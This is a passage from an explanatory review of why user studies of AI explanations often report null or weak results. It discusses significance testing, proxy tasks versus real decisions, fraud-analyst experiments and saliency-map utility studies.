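# Why user studies of AI explanations find weak or null results: the experimental design choices

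## How explanation user studies work and what a null result is

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how to show people why a model produced a particular output. In this field, an explanation is information presented alongside the output as the reason for it. It can be a list of the inputs that most affected the output, a few similar cases, a sentence of text, or a picture with some regions highlighted.

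Researchers test explanations on people in user studies. Participants work with a model's outputs, typically some with the explanation and some without, and the researchers compare how well they do. Many of these studies have found little or no benefit. That could mean that the explanations don't help or that the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit, and the reported result often looks the same in both cases.

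### One trial and the study around it

A participant sees a photograph on a screen, along with the label an image classifier has given it, "lorikeet" (a small parrot). The screen also shows a confidence score, which is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, and a saliency map, which is a heatmap that uses colour to mark the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier. The participant has to answer Yes or No to whether the label is right, and in this case the correct answer is No.

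Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, put 320 paid online participants through trials of this kind. Each person answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 more, including ten easy ones that checked whether people were following the instructions. About half the participants judged pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 categories, and the others judged pictures of dogs from 120 breeds. The classifier had labelled only a third of the images in the pool correctly, and half of its errors were on images that the researchers had altered to fool it. One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Other groups also saw a saliency map or three similar images from the classifier's training set.

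On ImageNet, people with a saliency map from GradCAM, a widely used method, judged 72.58% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.44% for people with only the confidence score. On the dogs, the figures were 60.56% with the map and 61.71% with only the confidence score. Neither difference was significant. Within each group, the standard deviation between participants was eight to eleven percentage points, much larger than the differences between the groups.

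The experiment has the same parts as nearly all such studies, starting with a task, which here is accepting or rejecting a label. Another common task is forward simulation, in which people predict what the model will output for a given input. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it with 64 people, who had to say whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them. Half the participants also got saliency maps for those 12 examples, but nobody got one for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

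The conditions are the versions of the display that the researchers compare. The most important one for judging an explanation is the AI-only condition, in which people see the model's output without an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of two earlier experiments, defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. Researchers can also include a group that gets no help from a model, to test whether the model itself helps.

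The usual outcome measure is accuracy, and some studies record time, how often people agree with the model, or answers to a questionnaire. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted the measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and model. They also separate how well people think they understand a model from how well they do when tested, since the two often differ. The same explanation can therefore show a benefit on a questionnaire and none on a test.

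Researchers also have to decide whether each participant sees one condition (a between-participant design) or all of them (a within-participant design). Nguyen and colleagues chose a between-participant design because switching between kinds of explanation would have complicated the training and made the task harder. A within-participant design needs fewer people because each participant serves as their own comparison, so studies with doctors or other scarce experts favour it. However, what participants learn in one condition can carry over into the next. About 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed were between-participant and about 30% were within-participant.

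The remaining 15% or so mixed the two designs. For instance, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) assigned people to one of three groups, which got no model, a model's recommendation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation. People in the last group saw one style of explanation for half the session and another style for the other half.

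### Three levels of evaluation

Accepting or rejecting bird labels differs from the tasks people would need a classifier for. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed sorting evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use, and the field still uses these levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, or a shortened version of it. It measures how well the explanation serves its purpose, such as finding errors, learning new facts or reducing discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to compare the explanation's help with the help people get from explanations written by other people, which is a demanding baseline.

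Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Lay participants can do these tasks, so the studies are cheaper and can have larger samples. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output. The experiments with lorikeets, cats and horses are human-grounded evaluations.

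Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants, so the researcher computes a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation. In the "pointing game", for example, a saliency map scores a hit if its most intense point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that kind of model.

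Much of the research on explainable AI uses only such scores. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. They checked only papers whose title or abstract used terms for user testing, so the true share is probably higher. They calculate that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

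### Three findings that go by the name of null

When a user study finds no benefit, people call the result null. The term covers at least three findings, which support different conclusions.

The most common null result is a difference that is not statistically significant. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. This frequency is called the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a typical case. On a task built from census data, people did better with a model's prediction than without one, but adding an explanation to the prediction made no significant further difference (p = 0.28).

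With a p-value of 0.28, the data do not give strong evidence of a difference, but they do not show that there is none. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, use the same value in a worked example about heart rates in two small groups. They treat a gap of up to three beats per minute as unimportant. Their data neither establish a difference nor rule out one larger than that, so the result is inconclusive. However, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, estimate that in 76% to 85% of the psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding, researchers took it to mean no effect.

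A much stronger finding is that any effect is negligible. No statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero. But researchers can name the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. For lower back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, that threshold can be 9 millimetres, the point at which patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same.

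*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of null result from a single study. Its 200 participants saw a curve with a heatmap on it and had to predict whether a simulated AI would call the curve Class A or Class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. The heatmap covered exactly that stretch for one group and was shifted sideways for the others, overlapping the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers decided beforehand that the smallest drop in accuracy that mattered was ten percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 test questions.

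Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when overlap went from 100% to 85%, and by 1.9 points when it went from 70% to 55%. Neither drop was significant, so a paper that reported only significance would have described them the same way. But the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point drop, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. That result is inconclusive because the interval includes both the ten-point loss and no loss at all. The interval for the 1.9-point drop ran from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 3.2. This excludes the ten-point loss, so Baer and colleagues could report that there was no meaningful difference.

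Even this result has limited meaning. The two groups with the worst heatmaps scored 54.4% and 52.5% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so their accuracy could hardly have been lower. The study also compared only better and worse explanations, with no group that received none.

People also call a result null when the effect is real but too small to matter in use. Such an effect can still be statistically significant, and in a large enough sample it usually is. In the cat-and-horse experiment, participants with saliency maps predicted the network correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer in 14. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that the maps gave "very limited help" in anticipating the network's output, which stayed largely unpredictable even with the maps. They judged this without a set threshold for usefulness, and someone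 with a different use in mind could reasonably value five or six points more highly.

### How common nulls are

The most detailed count concerns saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, the earliest from 2016. All of them used saliency maps from real neural networks on images and measured what people did, rather than only how they rated their trust or satisfaction. Forty-seven of the studies compared the maps with a baseline that had no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3% reported some benefit, 70.2% reported some null effect, and 29.8% reported that people did worse with the maps on some measure.

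The percentages correspond to 26, 33 and 14 studies, which add up to 73 results from 47 studies. The categories overlap because one study can report different outcomes for different conditions or measures. At least 12 of the 47 must have reported both a benefit and a null effect. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues found a benefit, a null result and a harm under different conditions. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, weighted to match how often each kind occurs in practice, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8% accuracy, against 84.8% with the confidence score alone. When the altered pictures were included, GradCAM's advantage disappeared. On the dog pictures, people using a different saliency method were significantly less accurate, at 56.7% against 61.7%.

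So the percentages count how many studies contained an outcome, not how large or consistent it was. A study with a clear overall benefit and a loss in one condition counts equally as a benefit and as a loss, which is why Müller warns against reading much into the totals. The review also didn't filter studies by quality. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, including those that only stated in words whether a difference was significant. Some of the null results may therefore be based only on two averages that looked similar.

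The count does show that null results are common in this literature and often appear alongside benefits in the same study. The survey by Rong and colleagues covers more kinds of explanation and gives a similarly mixed picture, but its table of findings groups negative, mixed and non-significant results under one heading, so readers can't calculate a rate of nulls from it. Newer work also gives no sign that better heatmaps would resolve these mixed results. In the best condition of a 2026 study by Baer and colleagues, the heatmaps marked the right place by construction, but average accuracy was still only 69% because some participants did very well and others stayed close to chance.

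### Two readings of a null, and the opposite error

A non-significant result may mean that the explanation does not help people with the task, or that it helps but the study could not show it. The study may have had too few participants, the task may not have required what the explanation offered, or people may have had an easier way to reach the answer. Telling whether the explanation helps requires evidence beyond the p-value, such as a calculation of the effect size the study could have detected, or a test like the one Baer and colleagues used to exclude effects above a stated size.

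Design choices can also create an apparent benefit. Müller found that in ordinary image classification the few reported successes of saliency maps came from questionable methods or special experimental conditions. In one study, participants chose among four classes with generic names such as "class 1" and "class 2", each with its own saliency map. Only the maps distinguished the options, and the study compared participants' performance with random guessing, so a benefit was to be expected. Leaving out the no-explanation group has a similar effect. Rong and colleagues point out that when a study compares explanation methods only with one another, one will always perform best, even if people would have done just as well with no explanation.

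## Choosing the task: predicting the model or doing the real job

In a user study of explanations, the experimenter first chooses the participants' task, which is usually one of two kinds. Participants either predict what the model will output, which is called forward simulation, or do a decision task, in which they judge something about the world, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or whether a student will drop out of university. Researchers often use forward simulation as a proxy task for the decision the explanation should support. It is convenient because they always know the right answer, which is whatever the model outputs.

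The two questions give people different reasons to look at an explanation. Someone who has to predict the model needs the information about it that the explanation supplies. Someone who has to judge a payment can study the payment itself or accept the model's recommendation, without reading the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that people often will skip it, because they avoid the effort of thinking when they can, even in medical diagnosis. If that is right, a proxy task measures what people can get from an explanation when they have to study it, which may be more than they get in a decision task, where studying it is optional. The same explanation could then show a benefit in one experiment and a null result in the other, even if neither experiment contained a mistake.

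People do skip explanations in decision tasks. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of grades and background data, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

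The hidden instruction is a harsh test, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, people made their final choice in about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them. Skimming did not hurt their accuracy, either. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because harder cases take longer. Even a good explanation cannot do much for people's accuracy if they barely read it.

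### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The question for each plate was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and a simulated AI answered it correctly for 75% of the plates.

The AI's answers came with explanations in two styles. An example-based explanation showed four photographs of other plates that the AI supposedly treated as similar. A rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised and had fat content data for, so that people could apply general facts about ingredients to the plate in question. Either style could expose a mistake. In one case, the four examples showed that the AI had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon,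 but the photograph showed apples and beets.

In the proxy task, 183 people answered the question "What will the AI decide?" They saw the true fat percentage, so that knowledge of nutrition would not matter. In the decision task, 102 people gave their own answer about the fat, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and its explanations. Everyone who saw explanations had one style for 12 plates and the other style for the remaining 12.

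| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI with examples (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust in the AI with rules (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Style that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Rules (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with examples | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with rules | 0.41 | 0.48 |

People trusted and preferred the examples when they had to predict the AI's output, but the rules when they had to make the decision themselves. A designer who used the proxy task to choose a style would therefore have picked examples, which were not what people preferred when making real decisions.

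The decision task also showed a performance difference that the proxy task had not. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with rules (p = 0.01). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates, so each person saw about three errors per style and caught roughly 1.9 of them with examples and 1.4 with rules. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with the two styles (78% and 81%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Reporting only overall accuracy would have given a null result and missed the difference in overreliance, which is accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

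Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, 61% of people said the rules took more thought than the examples. People may prefer the easier kind of explanation when they have to study it. When they can ignore it, they may leave the harder kind unread, accept the recommendation, and perhaps even take the harder explanation as a sign of a competent AI. This fits the results, but the researchers did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

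The experiment doesn't support a general argument against proxy tasks, though it has often been used as one. People doing the proxy task predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with both styles of explanation, so accuracy favoured neither. Trust and preference did reverse between the two tasks. However, the experiment covered only one topic and used a simulated AI, and the tasks differed in more than the question asked. The decision task paid $5 instead of $2, and its explanations also stated the AI's recommendation. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results, because the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

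The 64% is also lower than participants could have scored without reading the explanations. They knew the true fat content and the AI was right for 75% of the plates, so always predicting that the AI would answer correctly would have scored 75%. On the plates where the AI erred, participants scored about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because many expected the AI to be right. So this proxy task may not have made people use the explanations as much as the argument about attention requires, and its equal scores are weak evidence that the two styles were equally informative.

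A small follow-up study suggests that thinking aloud, like the question participants are asked, can direct their attention. Eleven people, most of them graduate students, did the decision task in a lab while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the results of the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people reason about them more. If so, think-aloud studies, a common way to find out how people use explanations, change how people use them. However, the lab participants may also simply have differed from the online ones.

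### What predicting the model can stand in for

Studies of saliency maps show the same split between the two kinds of task. In Müller's review of 68 studies, 54.4% used tasks that focused on the AI, such as predicting its output or noticing its biases, and 39.7% used tasks that focused on the image, such as identifying a bird or finding a disease. Benefits were more common in the AI-focused tasks, and were most consistent when people had to discover that a classifier was relying on something it should not, such as an artefact in the data. Saliency maps rarely helped with image-focused tasks, and this was usually true for both lay people and doctors reading medical scans. The clearest exception was teaching, where maps shown during training helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

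In AI-focused tasks, the maps helped mostly when the classifier was wrong, whereas in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right. The share of classifier errors that researchers include in a study can therefore determine whether it shows a benefit, and the same share can favour the explanation in one kind of task and count against it in the other.

This contrast is between different studies, with different images, participants and baselines, so some of it may not be due to the task. Only four of the 68 studies used both kinds of task. The review adds breadth to the food experiment, and it is also a reminder that predicting the model is sometimes the real job. Müller kept the AI-focused studies because developers and safety evaluators need to know what a classifier is doing. An engineer looking for bugs, for example, needs to understand the classifier, so the question about the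 bird would be the proxy.

Researchers disagree about whether forward simulation is a useful test of explanations meant for decision-makers. Baer and colleagues, who used it in their experiment with heatmaps on curves, accept that good predictions need not lead to good decisions. They still consider it a minimal requirement, because an explanation that does not help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to draw on, is unlikely to help them in practice. *CoAX* (2026), which builds a computer model of how people reason with explanations, likewise treats understanding the AI's predictions as a prerequisite for working with it effectively. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, think that the ability to predict a model is probably neither necessary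 nor sufficient, since people rarely have to do it in their work.

Whether forward simulation is a good test depends on how the explanation should help. In a decision task, the model's output is already on the screen, so nobody needs to predict it. An explanation might help a fraud analyst just by pointing to an odd delivery address, even if the analyst can't predict how the model will score the next payment. Forward simulation is a poor test of that kind of help, and a null result is only weak evidence that the explanation doesn't provide it. But if the explanation should help people recognise when the model is going wrong, they need some grasp of what the model responds to, so failing to predict its output is a bad sign. In either case, success in forward simulation is inconclusive, because people may not use the explanation when they don't have to.

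Researchers who can't study the real job can also simplify the decision instead of replacing it with a question about the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes such a study on peer review, where conference organisers have to match each submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. The researchers worked with a peer-review expert to design a proxy matching task for ordinary participants. People who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores. Matches improved with highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model. This kind of proxy leaves people free to ignore the extra information, as they would be at work, but Chen and Talwalkar warn that its results may not carry over to the real task either.

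### Two fraud studies with the same three analysts

Using the real task avoids the problem of using a proxy, but researchers still have to decide how closely to reproduce the conditions of the job. Two studies of fraud detection show how widely that choice can vary. Both used payments from the same online retailer, where a model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approves payments below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review the ones in between, where the model is least certain. The same three professional analysts took part in both studies.

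In the earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts worked in three stages, seeing first the payment data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then the data and score with an explanation. The explanations came from three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

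The analysts were right about 62.0% of payments with the data alone and 51.0% with the score added. With explanations as well, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%. Jesus and colleagues report in their summary that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Later accounts have overstated the result. For example, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe it as a statistically significant increase in the shorter 2024 version of their paper.

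The 51.0% baseline in this comparison was also unusually low. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so the analysts would have scored about the same by guessing at random. The explanations looked helpful compared with a condition in which the score had apparently made the analysts less accurate, but none of the three methods restored the accuracy they had without the model.

Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the study with the same explanation methods but payments the analysts had not seen before. They kept the order of the three stages and changed several design features to make the study more like the analysts' daily work.

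The share of fraudulent payments fell from 50% to 15%, the actual rate among payments that reach the analysts. People's decisions depend on how much fraud they expect. The error rates in the 2021 study imply that the analysts declined about 19% to 26% of payments, depending on the condition, although half were fraudulent. They may have expected as little fraud as in their normal job. The new rate also changes what accuracy measures. At 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, better than the analysts did in any condition of the second study.

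A rough calculation suggests that the fraud rate alone does not explain the different results. If the 2021 analysts had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 72% with the score alone and between 78% and 81% with explanations. The new rate could have closed this gap only by changing how the analysts behaved.

The second study also let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In the first study, they had to approve or decline, even when unsure. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated payment as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes, assuming the senior colleague would get it right.

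They also increased the number of payments to 500 in every condition, from 200 or 300, and added two conditions with placebo explanations to test whether the mere presence of an explanation had an effect. One set of placebos listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of the payment. Finally, they changed the main outcome from accuracy to money.

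### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy counts every error as one error. For the retailer, declining an honest customer and approving a thief are different kinds of loss, and both matter more when the payment is large. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured what they call percent dollar regret, which is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' errors lose:

percent dollar regret = 1 − (realised revenue ÷ possible revenue)

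Possible revenue is what the retailer would earn if every decision were correct. To calculate realised revenue, the researchers gave each of the four possible outcomes a weight and multiplied it by the value of the payment. They based the weights on four assumptions. A customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. A customer whose payment the analyst declines has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase rather than paying another way, and a 10% chance of never coming back. An approved fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees, attracts more fraud and risks penalties from card processors.

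For a payment of $100, the outcomes have these values:

| Payment | Analyst approves | Analyst blocks | Cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | $400 | $320 | $80 |
| Fraudulent | −$300 | $0 | $300 |

Approving a legitimate payment earns the retailer the $100 sale and an expected $300 of later purchases. If an analyst blocks it, half of customers pay another way and 90% return, so the retailer still expects $50 from the sale and $270 from later purchases. The error therefore costs $80. Blocking a fraudulent payment earns nothing, but approving it loses $300. Approving one fraudulent payment thus costs the retailer nearly four times as much as blocking one legitimate payment, although both errors lower an analyst's accuracy by the same amount.

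The formula for regret printed in the paper can mislead readers. It divides the total losses by possible revenue, but it adds a weight of −3 for each approved fraud, so missing a fraud would reduce the regret. Under the definition, an approved fraud raises the regret because it lowers realised revenue. The published results fit the definition. If all payments had the same value, the analysts' error rates with the data alone would give a regret of about 10.5%, close to the reported 9.5%, whereas the printed sign would give a negative number.

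Whether the study found a significant benefit from the model's score depended on the outcome measured. Adding the score to the payment data raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03) but lowered regret only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not significant. The analysts became less likely to block legitimate payments, which is the cheaper error, but caught about the same share of frauds as before (49.3% against 48.6%).

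Amarasinghe and colleagues settled the weights after the experiment, partly from conversations with the analysts, so the weights are open to dispute. In the longer version of the paper, they recalculated the regret for a wide range of weights, including some that make blocking a $100 sale costlier than approving a $100 fraud. No combination produced a significant difference between any two conditions, so the null result for money does not depend on the weights they chose.

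### What the second fraud study found

The table shows the two studies side by side. From the third row down, the analysts saw the listed explanation along with the data and the score.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per decision, 2024 | Regret, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
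| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the second study, decisions were about 28 seconds faster with the score alone (p = 0.0001). Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, and with an assumed penalty of ten minutes each, that drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The size of the time saving therefore depends heavily on the assumed penalty, though a retailer that pays senior staff to investigate would still value fewer escalations.

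None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, regret or escalation compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). Accuracy and regret were about the same with placebo explanations as with real ones. The analysts caught between 38% and 41% of the frauds with the real explanations and 49% with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments and this difference was not significant, but it does not suggest that a larger study would have found a benefit.

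Interviews afterwards showed that the analysts treated the explanations differently, as we would expect from the argument about attention. One stopped using explanations that did not make sense and so worked faster, while another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts would skip some of this checking with live payments, in which case the experiment exaggerated the delay. The order of the conditions may also have mattered. The analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they had time to learn to ignore the lists before the placebos appeared.

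Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can change the conclusion about an explanation method. The two studies are consistent with that, but they can't show which choice was responsible. The fraud rate, the options, the outcome and the sample size all changed between the studies, and the analysts had practice from the first study by the time they did the second. Chance may also have contributed.

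The two studies' results are also closer than the papers suggest. Neither study found a significant difference between accuracy with the explanations and accuracy with the score alone, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the explanations. The studies differ most clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost six in the second. Finding out why would require changing one feature at a time, for example by giving analysts the same task at two fraud rates.

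### Confidence without better decisions

In the second fraud study, the explanations raised the analysts' confidence and their ratings of the information they were shown, but did not improve their decisions. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Only the last two increases were significant. The analysts escalated about as many payments as before, which suggests that the extra confidence did not affect what they did.

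The same mismatch appears in the proxy studies. In the matching task that Chen and Talwalkar describe, most participants thought the explanation methods' highlights were helpful. They were more confident with the highlights, but their matches got worse. In the food experiment, the people making decisions preferred the rules but caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings only in addition to measures of performance. Ratings are still somewhat informative, since people are unlikely to keep using a tool they dislike.

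When the placebo explanations appeared at the end of the experiment, the fraud analysts' confidence fell back to about the level it had with the score alone. They also rated the information worse than in any earlier condition, although they still had the payment data and the score. Growing practice or politeness therefore cannot fully explain their ratings. The analysts could tell a plausible explanation from a meaningless one, but they performed about equally well with both.

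## Whether the explanation contains what the task needs

Two studies can give participants the same instruction, such as "predict what the classifier will output", and still require different knowledge. Participants in one study may only need to notice that the classifier reacts to snow in the background, while those in another may have to work out why it confuses two species of fox. An explanation that reveals the classifier's reaction to snow may not help anyone understand the fox errors, so a null result may simply mean that the explanation lacked the information the task required.

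*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps on three image-classification tasks, using the same procedure for each, with 1,150 online participants. The maps helped people predict the classifier's output in two of the tasks but not in the third.

### One procedure, three tasks

In each of three rounds, participants studied five training images and the classifier's output for each. Six of the eight groups also saw saliency maps, with a different method for each group. Another group saw placebo maps, which marked whatever stood out visually in the image and did not depend on the classifier. The last group saw no explanation.

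Everyone then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. Nobody saw explanations for these test images, because a map might have revealed the output, but people could look back at the training images from that round. About 240 people per task passed the screening, or roughly 30 per group.

The tasks required different kinds of knowledge:

- **Detecting a bias.** The classifier sorted huskies from wolves, but it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
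- **Learning a strategy.** The classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape. It seemed to use fine details, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Understanding errors.** The classifier often confused two animals from ImageNet, the kit fox and the red fox.

In the two animal tasks, half of the outputs that people saw were wrong, so naming the animal correctly would have scored only 50%.

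Colin and colleagues call the participant a meta-predictor, meaning someone who learns to predict another predictor. They measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves the meta-predictor's accuracy:

Utility-K = accuracy after K training images with explanations ÷ accuracy after the same K images without explanations

K is 5, 10 or 15, depending on the round. In the first round of the husky and wolf task, people who had studied GradCAM maps predicted 77.6% of the outputs correctly, and people without explanations predicted 55.7%, so the score is 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. It was 1.29 after the second round and 1.34 after the third. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these values, which is close to their average. For GradCAM, it is 1.34.

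Because the score is a ratio, it has less room to rise in tasks where people already do well. In the leaf task, people without explanations averaged 75%, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33.

The table gives the overall scores. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than no explanation.

| Shown with the training images | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
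| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three methods helped with the huskies and wolves and three helped with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. The eight groups did not differ significantly on the foxes. With groups of 30, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but no method scored above 1.00, so the data show no sign of one.

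The plain gradient method tied for last on the huskies and wolves and tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. Gradient maps tend to break a large important area into scattered specks, which obscures a broad cue like snow but does little harm when the cue is a thin vein. GradCAM and Occlusion mark broad patches, which suit a background better than a vein. All six methods show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but if Colin and colleagues are right, the coarseness of a map can still determine whether it fits the task. However, they proposed this after seeing the results, and the scores on the leaves were close together.

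### Why the maps did not help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues then looked for a property of the maps that could explain the failure on the foxes. They started with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. For their main measure, Deletion, they removed the pixels that a map marked as most important and recorded how far the classifier's score for the class fell. A steep fall means the map marked pixels the classifier used.

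The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better.

With only six methods per task, these comparisons are rough. Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, a known flaw that favours explanation methods that use the same replacement. But other researchers have found similar gaps between automated scores and people. Müller reviewed 68 studies, 14 of which compared the two, and concludes that they typically diverge. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common automated metrics only weakly matched people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Combining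 more metrics often made the match worse. However, people were rating the quality of the explanations, which can differ from how much the explanations help them.

Faithfulness still matters, but a method with a better faithfulness score is not reliably more useful. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, some differences in correctness changed how well people predicted the AI, but others did not.

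Colin and colleagues also considered whether the fox maps were too complex to understand. They estimated each map's complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink it. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were not complex enough for complexity to explain their failure.

They favoured the explanation that the two foxes look too alike. They took the regions that each map marked as most important in the two classes and used a program that approximates human judgements to score how similar those regions looked. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all the methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the marked regions looked more alike.

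They concluded from this that saliency maps show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which feature of that part it responds to. A person can guess the rule at once if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they can't tell whether the classifier responds to the ears' shape, width or something else, and the other fox's ears look much the same.

### How well the evidence supports this conclusion

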